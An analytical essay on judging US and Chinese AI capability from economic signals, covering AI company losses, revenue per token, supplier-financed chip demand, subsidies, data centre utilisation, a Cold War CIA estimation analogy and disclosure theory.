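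Anthropic's net loss doesn't show how much money it was using up. The company lost $104 billion over nine months, but its operating loss was only $1.3 billion. Most of the difference, $94 billion, came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. The notes entitle investors to shares, so as Anthropic's expected share price rose, accounting rules required it to record the increase in what it owed them as a loss. The same thing happened in 2025, when $34 billion of Anthropic's $42 billion loss was an accounting charge, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026).

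Excluding that charge, Anthropic lost about $1.70 for every dollar of revenue in 2025. MiniMax lost about $3.20, and Zhipu about $6.50. These ratios are only roughly comparable because the companies define their losses differently. A large loss can result from weak sales or from heavy investment in the next model. Zhipu's loss grew mainly because its research and development spending rose by 45%.

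Anthropic can now pay most of its running costs from revenue, but most of its cash has come from investors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calculated that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Its operations generated another $6.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Compute and other commitments due in the year from October total $69.8 billion, which would take most of its revenue at the October run rate. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was larger than its revenue, so it depends much more on outside funding.

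Mowshowitz also considered whether revenue follows the quality of a company's models. He linked Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to users' dislike of several Claude Opus models and to OpenAI's impressive Astra. After a slower period, OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50% that quarter, about as fast as Anthropic's. That fits his explanation, but OpenAI's run rate then stayed flat for two months. He also mentioned claims that customers use less AI in the summer. Quarterly revenue is too crude to separate these causes.

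### Revenue per token

Dividing revenue by tokens gives a rough measure of how much customers pay for a company's output:

revenue per million tokens = annualized revenue ÷ (365 × millions of tokens per day)

OpenAI's $40 billion of annualized revenue and 22 trillion tokens a day work out to $4.98 per million tokens, compared with $0.06 for ByteDance. This ratio of 82 to 1 is weaker evidence of better American models than its size suggests, because the two figures cover different things. OpenAI's revenue includes ChatGPT subscriptions, while its token count covers only the API. ByteDance's token count probably includes free use of its own apps.

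Neither company publishes the figures needed to correct this, but two assumptions show how much it could matter:

| Calculation | OpenAI | ByteDance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published figures | $4.98 | $0.06 | 82 |
| If a quarter of OpenAI's revenue comes from the API | $1.25 | $0.06 | 20 |
| If, in addition, customers pay for a fifth of ByteDance's tokens | $1.25 | $0.30 | 4 |

A ratio of about 4 seems reasonable based on list prices. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol costs 4.7 times as much as ByteDance's Doubao 2.1 Pro for both new input and output, at seven yuan to the dollar.

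Free consumer products probably account for much of the rest. The Doubao app had more than 200 million daily users in the first half of 2026 but earned less than a million yuan a day, mostly from e-commerce commissions, according to a LatePost report cited in 凤凰网's *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026). That is less than half a Chinese cent per user per day, or at most about $52 million a year for the whole app. If the app accounted for a third of ByteDance's tokens, it earned less than a quarter of a US cent per million tokens, which is below even DeepSeek's cheapest rate for cached input.

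Doubao's low revenue is very weak evidence about its quality, because the revenue mainly shows that ByteDance has not made users pay. ByteDance may want to build an audience before it charges, and free rivals would make charging difficult even for an excellent chatbot. Doubao's 200 million users show that it is good enough to use for free.

That leaves a price gap of roughly four or five to one. Richer American customers could explain some of it, but the price gap between Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek's V3 was about as wide on OpenRouter, where the same customers can choose either. MiniMax earned 70% of its 2025 revenue outside China, so selling abroad does not by itself produce American levels of revenue.

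Weaker competition is harder to rule out, because only Anthropic and its partners can sell Claude, while competition between hosts holds down the price of open-weight models. But if Claude were no better than its cheaper rivals, price cuts such as OpenAI's for Luna should have hurt Anthropic badly. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that its own price reductions and discounts cost it about $600 million between the second and third quarters, only about 3% of what its revenue would otherwise have been. Customers evidently did not regard the cheap models as close substitutes, although some may have stayed because switching was inconvenient.

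Huxiu suggests speed as another explanation for the premium. A company can run its chips to answer each request faster or to process more tokens in total, but improving one reduces the other. American companies may sell fewer, faster tokens at a higher price, while Chinese companies sell slower ones in bulk. Part of the premium would then pay for chip time rather than a more capable model. Comparing prices for services that run at the same speed would show how large that part is.

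The remaining premium is reasonable evidence that the best American models are better at work customers will pay for. It cannot measure how many months ahead they are, because a small improvement may be worth a lot to a bank or a software company.

### When suppliers invest in their customers

Some demand for AI chips is supplier-financed, meaning that developers buy the chips with money from the companies that sell them. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer, which then buys $12 billion of chips from it. The chipmaker reports $12 billion of sales, but its own money could have paid for $10 billion of them. This makes demand for chips look stronger than it would be if developers had to rely on customers and independent investors.

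Anthropic has several such relationships. Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $74 billion on paper in an April filing, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon later invested another $5 billion and may add up to $20 billion more, while Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over ten years. When Anthropic went public, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD agreed to invest $26 billion, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. That equals 37% of the commitments due in the year from October, many of which are to the same group of companies.

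The investments also affect the suppliers' profits. Amazon recorded a $12.3 billion gain in one quarter, mainly from its Anthropic shares, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Analysts measuring Amazon's cloud sales should exclude that gain.

A simple way to discount for supplier finance is to subtract the investment from the sales:

minimum independent demand = supplier's sales − its investments in the customers that bought from it

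If the chipmaker in the example sold $30 billion of chips in total, between $20 billion and $30 billion of that demand was independent of its investment. The figure could exceed $20 billion because the developer might have bought the same chips with other money.

The developer's own revenue helps to narrow this range. Anthropic's customers paid it $17 billion in the third quarter, 1.7 times its compute costs, so its current purchases need little or no discount. Its future commitments are less secure, because Anthropic can meet them only if its revenue keeps growing or investors provide more money. These commitments came to $900.9 billion by November, including $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030. OpenAI's revenue covers less than half of its operating costs, so its purchases need a larger discount wherever its suppliers are also its investors.

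The same test applies in China. Alibaba has invested in Moonshot AI and also sells cloud computing. If Moonshot rents chips from Alibaba, it may be paying partly with Alibaba's own investment. In both countries, such revenue is weaker evidence of demand, but installed chips add the same computing capacity whoever paid for them.

### What share prices add

A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn, so it can change long before revenue does. In principle, it combines the knowledge of thousands of people who lose money when they are wrong, much as the prices of lithium shares did in Alchian's case. But a country's AI capability is only one influence on a company's future profits.

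Anthropic's listing shows how imprecise the estimates are. On 17 November 2026, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share. Anthropic (2026) sold the shares at $83. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026) reports that they opened at $111.50 on 19 November, 34% above the sale price. That raised the company's implied value from more than $1.4 trillion to about $1.9 trillion without any comparable news about its models. Companies often set the offer price low to ensure that all the shares sell, but a gap that large still makes valuation a poor measure of capability.

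Valuations are hard to compare between countries. In early 2026, investors valued Moonshot at $18 billion and Anthropic at $380 billion. Gordon reports that many global investors avoid Chinese startups because of Chinese regulation and pressure from Washington, so the gap reflects political risk and access to capital as well as the quality of the models. Zhipu's shares had risen by more than 570% from their offer price by April, but they often moved by over 10% in a single day.

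Changes in price can be more informative than price levels if the news behind them surprises investors. When Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth became public, the company's expected value in prediction markets fell by only about 4%. Mowshowitz thought the fall was small because investors already knew the company had been through a difficult period.

Nvidia's shares fell by 17% on 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released its R1 model. The fall cut Nvidia's market value by almost $600 billion, the largest one-day loss for any American company up to then. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run for V3, the base model for R1, cost less than $6 million in chip time, and investors feared that developers would need far fewer chips. Other share price movements fit this explanation. Broadcom, which also designs AI chips, fell by 17%, while Meta, which buys them, rose by about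 2%.

The fall is good evidence that DeepSeek's progress surprised American investors, but it doesn't show how capable R1 was. DeepSeek had published V3 and its cost a month earlier with no comparable reaction, so the market was slow to use public information. Nvidia's shares recovered about half of the loss the next day. Investors had expected cheaper AI to reduce total demand for chips, but the largest American buyers were still sharply increasing their capital spending in late 2026. Demand had not fallen, perhaps because lower costs made more uses worthwhile.

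### What interest rates add

Share prices can rise because one company takes business from another, whereas AI that transformed the whole economy should also affect interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish set out the argument in *AGI and the EMH* (2023). People who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save today. People who fear that AI will kill them also have less reason to save. Either belief should push up real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. In a simple version of the model:

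real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of death + (γ × expected growth)

Here γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If γ is 1, impatience is 1%, growth is 2% and the risk is negligible, the real rate is 3%. If people expected AI to raise growth to 30% a year, the real rate would be 31%.

In a later paper, *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, the same researchers found that real interest rates tended to be higher in countries where forecasters expected faster growth. Because long-term real rates in 2023 were far below what the model predicts when transformative AI is imminent, the researchers concluded that bond investors did not expect it within about 30 years.

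The main objection is that the markets may have been wrong. An investor who expected much higher rates in ten years would have had to hold a losing position until others agreed, and someone who expected human extinction would have had little reason to bet on it. Todd found that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress, so bond investors may have too. Interest rates are also a poor way to compare countries, because capital moves across borders and a breakthrough in one country could raise rates in many.

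Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, measured how US bond yields moved around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields on ordinary government bonds, inflation-protected bonds and corporate bonds typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. If investors had treated the releases as evidence of faster growth, yields should have risen. Using a model similar to the one above, they concluded that investors had lowered their growth forecasts or had come to see extreme outcomes, good or bad, as less likely.

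That result is surprising, and it rests on a small number of releases. Inflation figures and central bank decisions also move bond yields over several weeks, and a few that coincided with releases could affect the average. Even if the releases did cause the falls, yields respond to how a model compares with what investors expected, so a very capable model could lower yields if investors had expected an even better one.

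## Subsidies and state ownership

Prices, revenue and capital spending are informative mainly because somebody is risking money. A company builds a data centre if it expects customers, and customers pay for a model if the output is worth more to them than the price. Public money makes both signals less reliable, because a government may finance a data centre that nobody needs or pay part of a customer's bill. China and the United States both subsidise AI, though mostly in different ways.

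| Channel | Signal affected | Usual bias |
|---|---|---|
| State funds and bank credit | Capital spending | Overstates expected demand |
| Discounted electricity | Prices | Understate running cost |
| Vouchers for buyers | Use and revenue | Overstate what buyers would pay for themselves |
| State-owned operators | Capital spending and token totals | Overstate commercial demand |
| Government purchases | Revenue | Overstates success in open competition |

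### State funds and bank credit

Suppose a data centre costs 1 billion yuan and will earn 30 million yuan a year after running costs. A private investor who wants an 8% return needs 80 million a year and turns the project down. A state bank that charges 2% interest needs only 20 million, so the project goes ahead. Capital spending rises by 1 billion yuan even though the builder expects few customers.

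Much of China's public spending on computing is part of Eastern Data, Western Computing, a national programme that began in 2022. It has eight regional hubs, several of them in the west, where land and power are cheap. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) explains that central government funds and very long-term treasury bonds pay for national data infrastructure, and that Chinese analysts consider state-owned companies the programme's leading investors. Local governments add their own funds, and state banks lend. In January 2025, Bank of China promised the AI industry at least 1 trillion yuan of financial support over five years.

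The published sums range from billions to trillions of yuan and measure very different things:

| Sum in yuan | What it is | Problem for an analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Over 7 trillion | Projected investment in 2026 in the national computing network "and related fields" | Probably includes other infrastructure |
| 344 billion | Capital of the third national chip fund (2024) | For the chip industry, over many years |
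| 60 billion | Capital of the national AI fund (2025) | Almost all of it comes from the chip fund |
| 43.5 billion | Direct investment in the eight hubs by June 2024 | Mixes public and private money |
| 24.7 billion | State investment in data centres in 2024 | Covers a single year |
| 2 billion | Industry fund of Jiujiang, a city in Jiangxi province | Also pays for power infrastructure |

The 7 trillion yuan figure comes from the state planning agency, and CGTN, a state broadcaster, converts it to $968 billion. That would be about a third more than Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together expect to spend in 2026. But the total probably covers several networks, since CGTN lists the computing network as a national priority alongside water, power and transport networks.

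Adding the chip fund to the AI fund would count nearly 60 billion yuan twice. A fund's size also overstates what it has spent. Jiujiang's fund, for example, had paid out 1.085 billion of its 2 billion yuan by June 2026, according to 张 and 徐 (2026).

The 24.7 billion yuan was about ten times the figure for 2023, according to a Reuters report that Developing Telecoms summarised. In the year of that increase, developers cancelled more than 100 projects because they were not financially viable, so the growth was a poor sign of demand.

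### Cheap electricity and vouchers

The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* reports that in November 2025 China began to subsidise up to half the electricity bill of data centres that use Chinese chips, to offset the extra power those chips need. At the sites compared earlier, Huawei's chips at Horinger used about 2.5 times as much power for the same computing as Nvidia's at Colossus 2. A 50% discount would reduce the difference in electricity cost to about 1.25 times, but would not change the power use.

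The electricity discount has a fairly small effect on the price of computing, because chips cost much more than the electricity to run them. At Horinger, one H100e needs about 2.9 kW including overheads. At an illustrative price of 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour, that power costs about 17 US cents an hour, and the full discount would save 8 cents. If the chips cost $40,000 per H100e, as Epoch AI's guess for the Ascend 950DT implies, and last five years, they cost 91 cents an hour. The discount therefore lowers the combined cost by about 8%, or less if servers and buildings are included, so it cannot by itself explain why a Chinese model sells for a fifth of an American model's price.

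Compute vouchers, which local governments give to companies and universities, cover part of the buyer's computing bill. The seller's list price need not change, and may even rise because customers care less about it. Vouchers therefore mainly inflate use and revenue. If a voucher covers half of a 100,000 yuan bill, the seller reports 100,000 yuan of revenue, but the customer has shown only that it will pay 50,000 yuan.

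Chinese cities introduced these vouchers in 2023, and The Strategist notes that Beijing, Shanghai and Chengdu offer better terms than poorer western cities. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, sets aside 128 million yuan a year for its computing and AI industries, including 50 million for compute vouchers and 20 million for vouchers to use AI models, according to 廉 (2026). At $2 an hour, the rent that DeepSeek assumed in its cost estimate, 50 million yuan would rent about 400 H100e for a year. The city's AI computing capacity is about 120,000 PFLOPS, or roughly 120,000 H100e if officials counted at 16-bit precision. Even if the vouchers paid only half of each bill, they would support less than 1% of that capacity. Vouchers can help a small company a great deal, but on this scale they could not explain a large rise in national use.

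### State telecom operators

China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom build data centres, rent out computing power and sell tokens. The state controls all three, so they can build ahead of demand for longer than a private company could. China Mobile budgeted 37.3 billion yuan for computing in 2025, a quarter of its planned capital spending of 151.2 billion. China Telecom planned capital spending of 83.6 billion yuan and China Unicom about 55 billion, and they planned to raise their computing budgets by 22% and 28% respectively. Most of the three companies' combined 290 billion yuan was for other purposes, such as phone and broadband networks, so the total would greatly overstate their investment in AI.

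The operators' spending has produced some large sites. According to CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), China Mobile's data centre in Harbin has 6.93 EFLOPS of AI computing power and is the largest single cluster built by any telecom operator in the world. That would be about 7,000 H100e if the figure is at 16-bit precision, less than a tenth of Horinger's capacity.

The operators also began selling token plans in 2026, after the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) had called for cheaper computing for small companies. Xinhua interviewed a China Mobile customer who pays about 60 yuan a month for an AI agent on a cloud phone, including 50 million tokens. This works out to 1.2 yuan per million tokens if the customer uses them all, a fifth of what ByteDance charges for new input to Doubao 2.1 Pro, but 12 yuan per million if the customer uses only a tenth. The plan's price is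 therefore a poor measure of the cost of computing unless China Mobile also publishes how much its customers use.

Such plans could quickly raise national token totals. Ten million customers with this allowance could use almost 17 trillion tokens a day, about 3% of the reported total for June. Growth from these plans is evidence that the operators can distribute AI widely, but much weaker evidence that people would have chosen it without a bundle.

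The operators have commercial reasons to enter this market. China's telecom revenue fell by 2.1% to 887.3 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to 中国电子报's *上半年移动互联网流量同比增长17.7%* (2026), and any phone company with falling revenue would look for something new to sell. State ownership doesn't mean that all of their investment is political, though it makes it harder to tell how much is commercial.

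### Government customers

A ministry or state-owned company may choose a domestic model because it was told to, so its purchases are weaker evidence of the model's quality than those of a private company that can choose freely. By June 2026, 91 organisations in Hohhot had installed DeepSeek's models, which 廉 presents as a success of the city's AI policy. Some may have compared several models first, but the total does not show how many did so and how many followed a policy.

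CAICT's breakdown of computing power by user puts an upper limit on this bias. Internet companies account for 53%, services for 18%, government for 9%, and telecoms, manufacturing, education and finance for 4% each. Even if all use in government, telecoms, education and finance followed state instructions, that would be 21% of the total. But the breakdown covers computing power rather than revenue, and a developer that sells mainly to local governments would depend on them far more. For individual companies, foreign sales are a useful check because Beijing can't instruct customers abroad. MiniMax earned 70% of its 2025 revenue outside China, so most of its revenue did not depend on such instructions.

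### American subsidies

The largest American subsidies are tax rules. Since 2025, companies have been able to deduct the full cost of new servers from their taxable profits in the first year, a form of accelerated depreciation. At the federal rate of 21%, a $100 server reduces that year's tax by $21. If the company had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it would save $4.20 a year. The total saving is the same, but at an interest rate of 8%, getting it all in the first year is worth about $2.90 more.

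Accelerated depreciation works like a price cut of about 3% on qualifying capital spending. It is worth most to profitable companies such as Google, because companies with no taxable profit have to wait for the benefit. The distortion per dollar is small, but American companies spend so much that the total is large. If $400 billion of their capital spending in 2026 qualified, the benefit would be nearly $12 billion, more than three times China's reported state investment in data centres in 2024.

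Most American states also exempt data centre equipment from sales tax. The exemption cost Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, about $928 million in the 2023 financial year. A 6% sales tax would add $6 to every $100 spent on servers, so the exemption can be worth about twice as much as the federal rule. Because many states offer the exemption, it probably affects where companies build more than how much they build. A construction boom in one state is therefore weaker evidence of demand than a rise in construction nationally.

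Support for chipmaking affects construction spending. Congress provided $39 billion in 2022 for chip factories in the United States, and in 2025 it raised a tax credit for them from 25% to 35% of the cost. This spending may rise years before the factories produce anything, and many of them will not make AI chips.

In August 2025 the US government also agreed to buy about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. The money came from awards it had already made to the company, so adding the purchase to the awards would count the same money twice, as can happen with China's chip and AI funds. The stake also makes Intel's share price harder to interpret, because investors may value the shares more highly if they expect further government help, even if they think no better of Intel's chips.

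Defence contracts are still small compared with commercial sales. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Even if Anthropic received the full $200 million in one year, that would equal 0.25% of its October 2026 revenue run rate. Government purchases could matter much more to a smaller company that sells mainly to the military.

American subsidies generally leave a private company paying most of the cost, so it still loses money if customers don't come. In China, a local government or state-owned company may bear the loss, so there is more reason to doubt that spending there reflects expected demand. But private Chinese companies such as Tencent risk their own money, so their capital spending should be interpreted the same way as Google's.

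### Are China's data centres empty?

Many new Chinese data centres seemed to have almost no customers in early 2025. AIwire's *China’s Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) summarised an MIT Technology Review investigation, which cited Chinese reports that up to 80% of newly built computing resources were unused. But in July 2026 China's industry ministry (MIIT) put the "overall rack utilization rate" at 71.4%, according to CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots* (2026).

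These and other published figures measure different things:

| Figure | Date | What it appears to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% in use | 2024 | Ordinary processors in privately held servers |
| Up to 80% unused | Early 2025 | Newly built computing resources |
| 34–41% in use | May 2025 | Racks in three western clusters |
| As low as 20–30% in use | 2025 | The emptier data centres |
| 40–50% counts as good | November 2025 | Share of a chip's theoretical speed that it reaches in training |
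| Rarely above 20% | June 2026 | Use of rented AI chips by most customers |
| 71.4% in use | June 2026 | Racks in the whole country |

A rack is the frame that holds servers. Rack utilization normally means the share of rack space that contains equipment, whether or not the equipment is doing anything. It includes equipment with no AI chips, so a rack full of hard drives counts as used. Hanso cites a Beijing industry association that found many data centres in western China storing data instead of processing it, which Chinese analysts mockingly called "Eastern Data, Western Storage".

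Xinhua made the meaning of the 71.4% less clear by calling it the operating rate of computing facilities and leaving out the word "rack", which makes it sound as if the chips were busy 71.4% of the time. The similar figure of 73.0% that the National Bureau of Statistics' *Industrial Capacity Utilization Rate in the Second Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives for Chinese industry is not comparable, because it concerns factories' output.

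The 5% figure is no better as a guide to AI. It comes from a state research centre's report on cloud computing, cited in The Star's *Tech war* (2024), and concerns ordinary processors. Companies often leave these processors idle because they buy enough to cover their busiest hour.

In 中国证券报's interview *从一度电到“一度算力”* (2026), Fang Lei, chairman of the computing company DataCanvas, said that most customers, apart from developers of large models, rarely use more than 20% of the AI chips they rent for a single purpose. Fang has a commercial reason to emphasise this waste, because his company charges customers only for the computing they use. His account still explains how customers can complain of a shortage while many chips sit idle.

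The measures can all be accurate because each describes a different stage:

useful share of capacity = racks filled × time chips are busy × speed reached while busy

If 71.4% of racks hold AI servers, their chips are busy 20% of the time, and busy chips reach 45% of their theoretical speed, the useful share is 6.4%. The true figure should be higher, because developers of large models keep their chips much busier and the 45% applies to training. The formula would also give a low result for the United States, where chips rarely reach their theoretical speed.

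Location and hardware explain why some capacity sits idle despite cheap electricity. Hanso reports that a fast data line from west to east costs about 160,000 yuan a month, which can be 75% of the cost of a computing job. Data from Qingyang, in Gansu province, travel west to Lanzhou before going east to the coastal cities. Some western data centres also lack the right processors or software for the work eastern customers want.

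CAICT found that use varied greatly between AI data centres, and said that those built by local governments and state investment companies particularly needed improvement. It also described a centre in the small city of Lichuan that was 80% full three months after it began offering DeepSeek's models, and another in Ningbo that had run at over 80% since 2023. CAICT chose these as successes, so they show that a local public data centre can find users, but not how often this happens.

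Some of the change between 2025 and 2026 is probably real. Chinese AI companies raised their prices in 2026 and paid for computing power in advance, which would make little sense if suitable chips were plentiful. Officials had also begun to deal with the surplus. Malay Mail (2025) carried a Reuters report that the state planning agency was reviewing the whole sector, while MIIT worked with the three telecom operators on a network to sell spare capacity. But in April 2026, CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026) described the mismatch between supply and demand as a growing constraint. It does not follow from the 71.4% that the problem has gone, or from the 80% that most of China's AI chips are idle today.

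### How the CIA doubled Soviet defence spending

American intelligence faced a similar problem during the Cold War. The Soviet government published a defence budget, but the CIA believed true spending was much higher. Soviet officials also set weapons prices, so a price in roubles did not show what a buyer would have paid in a market. Economists call prices set this way administered prices.

The CIA therefore built its own estimate from physical evidence. Analysts counted Soviet troops, ships, aircraft and missiles, using satellite photographs and other intelligence. For much of the equipment, they estimated what it would cost to make in the United States and converted the result into roubles:

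spending in roubles = number of weapons × cost in dollars × roubles per dollar

The last term was the weak point because the official exchange rate did not apply to tanks or missiles, so the CIA had to infer a rate from the few Soviet prices it knew. Suppose the Soviet Union made 1,000 tanks that would each cost $500,000 in an American factory. Their estimated cost would be 125 million roubles at 0.25 roubles per dollar, but 250 million at 0.5, even though the number of tanks is the same.

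This is roughly what happened in 1976, when new information about Soviet prices led the CIA to about double its estimate of Soviet defence spending in 1975, to 50–55 billion roubles. Its estimate of defence's share of the Soviet economy rose from 6–8% to 11–13%. The CIA attributed most of the change to prices and only a small part to finding more weapons.

CIA's *Mr. R. Helms' briefing notes on Soviet defense spending and economic policy* (1967) put Soviet military and space spending for 1967 at 20.4 billion roubles. After the revision, CIA's *Estimated Soviet Defense Spending Trends and Prospects* put it at 35 to 40 billion, or 1.7 to 2 times as much. The comparison is rough because the two documents may cover different activities or use different years' prices.

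The new figure changed the CIA's view of the Soviet economy more than its view of the Soviet armed forces. If the same weapons cost twice as many roubles, Soviet arms factories were much less efficient than the CIA had thought, and defence was a heavier burden on the economy. Someone who saw only the rouble total could easily have concluded that the Soviet Union had twice as many weapons as the CIA had thought.

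A parallel estimate in dollars depended much less on Soviet prices, so errors in those prices did not pass straight into the total. The CIA's *A Dollar Cost Comparison of Soviet and US Defense Activities 1966-76* estimated that Soviet defense activities in 1976 would have cost about $120 billion at American prices, a third more than the United States spent. This method had its own bias, because it valued poorly paid Soviet conscripts at American wages.

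*The CIA's Goof in Assessing the Soviets* disputed that prices alone explained the revision. It pointed out that the CIA had doubled its estimate of total Soviet defence spending and also doubled weapons' share of it, to about 40%, which made the estimated cost of Soviet weapons four times as high. The article argued that so large an increase must also involve more or better weapons than the CIA had assumed. This objection has some force, because a count of missiles does not show how accurate they are, and analysts had to judge quality before they could estimate cost.

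Disagreements over weapons costs continued for years. In 1986 the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows* reported that the CIA put growth in Soviet weapons purchases at about 1% a year, while the Pentagon's own intelligence agency put it at 3% to 4%. The Pentagon's agency looked only at 350 major weapons systems, so the two estimates did not cover the same purchases. Walsh argues that the American debate generally overlooked what the Soviet money bought, and that the weapons were often less effective than their cost suggested.

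### From roubles to chips

Analysts of Chinese AI often do the CIA's calculation in reverse. They know roughly how much a company or fund has spent, and divide that by a price per chip to estimate the number of chips. An error in the price then has the opposite effect, so a price that is too low makes the estimate too high.

China Mobile's 2025 computing budget was 37.3 billion yuan, or about $5.3 billion. An upper limit on the computing power it could buy comes from assuming that all of the money went on AI chips. At $16,000 per H100e, Epoch AI's assumption for Nvidia's B300, the budget would have bought 333,000 H100e. At $40,000, the figure implied for Huawei's Ascend 950DT, it would have bought 133,000, so the estimate varies by a factor of 2.5 depending on the chip. A subsidy adds to the uncertainty if it changes the price China Mobile pays or leads it to buy chips it would otherwise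 avoid.

Counting chips avoids this problem because subsidies change what a chip costs, not how many chips a facility contains. MIIT reported in July 2026 that China had 52 AI computing facilities with more than 10,000 accelerator cards each, or at least 520,000 cards in total. If each card had the computing power of an Ascend 910C, together they would provide about 395,000 H100e, almost five times as much as Horinger.

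Physical counts still need information about chip quality. Many of the 520,000 cards could be older and weaker than the 910C, and Epoch AI's large error at Huawei's Wuhu data centre came from assuming the wrong chips. Physical evidence is most reliable when it includes the type of chip as well as the number, and an independent observer can check it.

### What subsidies buy and reveal

A subsidised data centre can run the same models as one built for profit, so an analyst who dismisses unprofitable spending as waste can miss computing capacity. Guizhou, a poor southwestern province, has made no profit from its data centres despite heavy subsidies, according to The Strategist. Yet Xinhua's *China's data economy hits 6.78 trln yuan amid AI boom* (2026) reports that Guizhou's 50 main data centres had 176.57 EFLOPS of computing power by late July 2026, about 98% of it for AI. If officials counted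 at 16-bit precision, that is roughly 174,000 H100e, more than twice Horinger's total.

Idle capacity may also become useful later. Sixth Tone's *Can China’s Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?* compares China's empty data centres with the fibre-optic cables that American companies laid in the 1990s. By some estimates, 85% to 95% of that fibre was unused after the dot-com crash, but it later gave Google, Facebook and Netflix cheap capacity to grow. A government that can tolerate losses for several years might likewise have data centres ready when demand arrives.

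The comparison with fibre works better for buildings and power lines than for chips. Fibre can carry more data as the equipment at each end improves, whereas an AI chip's speed is largely fixed. If performance per watt keeps improving by 34% a year, a new system in five years will do more than four times as much work with the same electricity. An empty building with a grid connection could then house the new chips, but the old chips would be worth much less.

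Subsidies are also evidence of what a government wants. China limits its electricity discount to data centres that use domestic chips, which suggests it is willing to spend money to reduce its dependence on Nvidia. The discount is also weak evidence that Chinese chips are behind Nvidia's, because data centres using them would need less help with electricity bills if the chips were as efficient.

Local subsidies are a poorer guide to national priorities. Officials in western provinces hoped that data centres would raise local output and help their careers. Shaanxi built 22 large data centres even though the national programme had not chosen it as a hub. President Xi Jinping criticised this kind of competition, asking, "Do all provinces in the country have to develop industries in these directions?" Beijing has since told data centres to keep utilisation at 60% or more and restricted large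 new ones in cities where existing sites are less than half used.

Some local governments have changed what they pay for. Zhongwei, in the western region of Ningxia, now subsidises data centre builders only after they have found customers and installed the equipment. A new subsidised data centre there is better evidence of demand than one that a city subsidised while the building was still empty.

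## Strategic disclosure by companies and governments

Strategic disclosure means choosing what to publish, and when, to influence investors, rivals or governments. A company can publish an accurate figure and still mislead outsiders by leaving out another that would put it in context.

### Why silence usually counts as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined someone selling boxes that hold between zero and 100 apples. The seller can withhold the number but can't lie about it, because buyers can count the apples later. A seller with 100 apples will label the box. Buyers then know that an unlabelled box holds at most 99, so a seller with 99 also gains by labelling, and so on down, until buyers assume that an unlabelled box is empty. Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*,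 reached the same result for a salesman who can hide data but not falsify it, and called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

An analyst can apply the same scepticism to AI announcements. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company listed in Hong Kong, announced that it had trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) found this technically feasible and estimated that the final training run would have taken about 33 days. But Meituan did not publish how long the run took, how efficiently the chips worked or how often they failed. It must know at least the length of the run, so Grossman's reasoning suggests that the missing figures were unimpressive.

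Meituan also said the model has 1.6 trillion parameters. The model uses only about 48 billion of them for each token, so training it took about 1/33 of the computation that the full size would imply.

### When disclosure is costly

Meituan may have had a better reason for its silence, such as keeping technical details from rivals. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling can stop early if disclosure has a cost, for example because competitors or regulators use the information. Suppose that each apple is worth $1, every number of apples is equally likely and labelling a box costs the seller $10. If every seller with fewer than *t* apples stays silent, an unlabelled box is worth *t* ÷ 2 on average. A seller with exactly *t* apples gains nothing from labelling:

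t − cost = t ÷ 2, so t = 2 × cost

Sellers with fewer than 20 apples therefore stay silent. If the cost rises to $40, sellers with up to 80 apples also stay silent, and buyers can no longer infer from silence that a box is nearly empty. Zhu notes in slides on Verrecchia's model that the cost may fall over time, which would explain why some companies publish late. For example, an AI developer might describe a training method only after its rivals have found it themselves.

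Outsiders rarely know how much a disclosure would cost a company. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, therefore assume that only the company knows this cost. If half of the apple sellers face a cost of $10 and half a cost of $40, an unlabelled box is worth about $29 under their equation. Sellers with the higher cost then stay silent if their box holds up to 69 apples. Bertomeu and colleagues also found that managers often publish forecasts containing bad news, which the simplest cost models do not predict. The evidence on whether competition makes companies more secretive is mixed, according to *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026).

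An investor may see a Chinese developer's large stock of Nvidia chips as a strength, while a US official may see it as evidence of smuggling. A developer may therefore hide its chip count because it has more chips than it could legally buy, so analysts can't assume that it has few.

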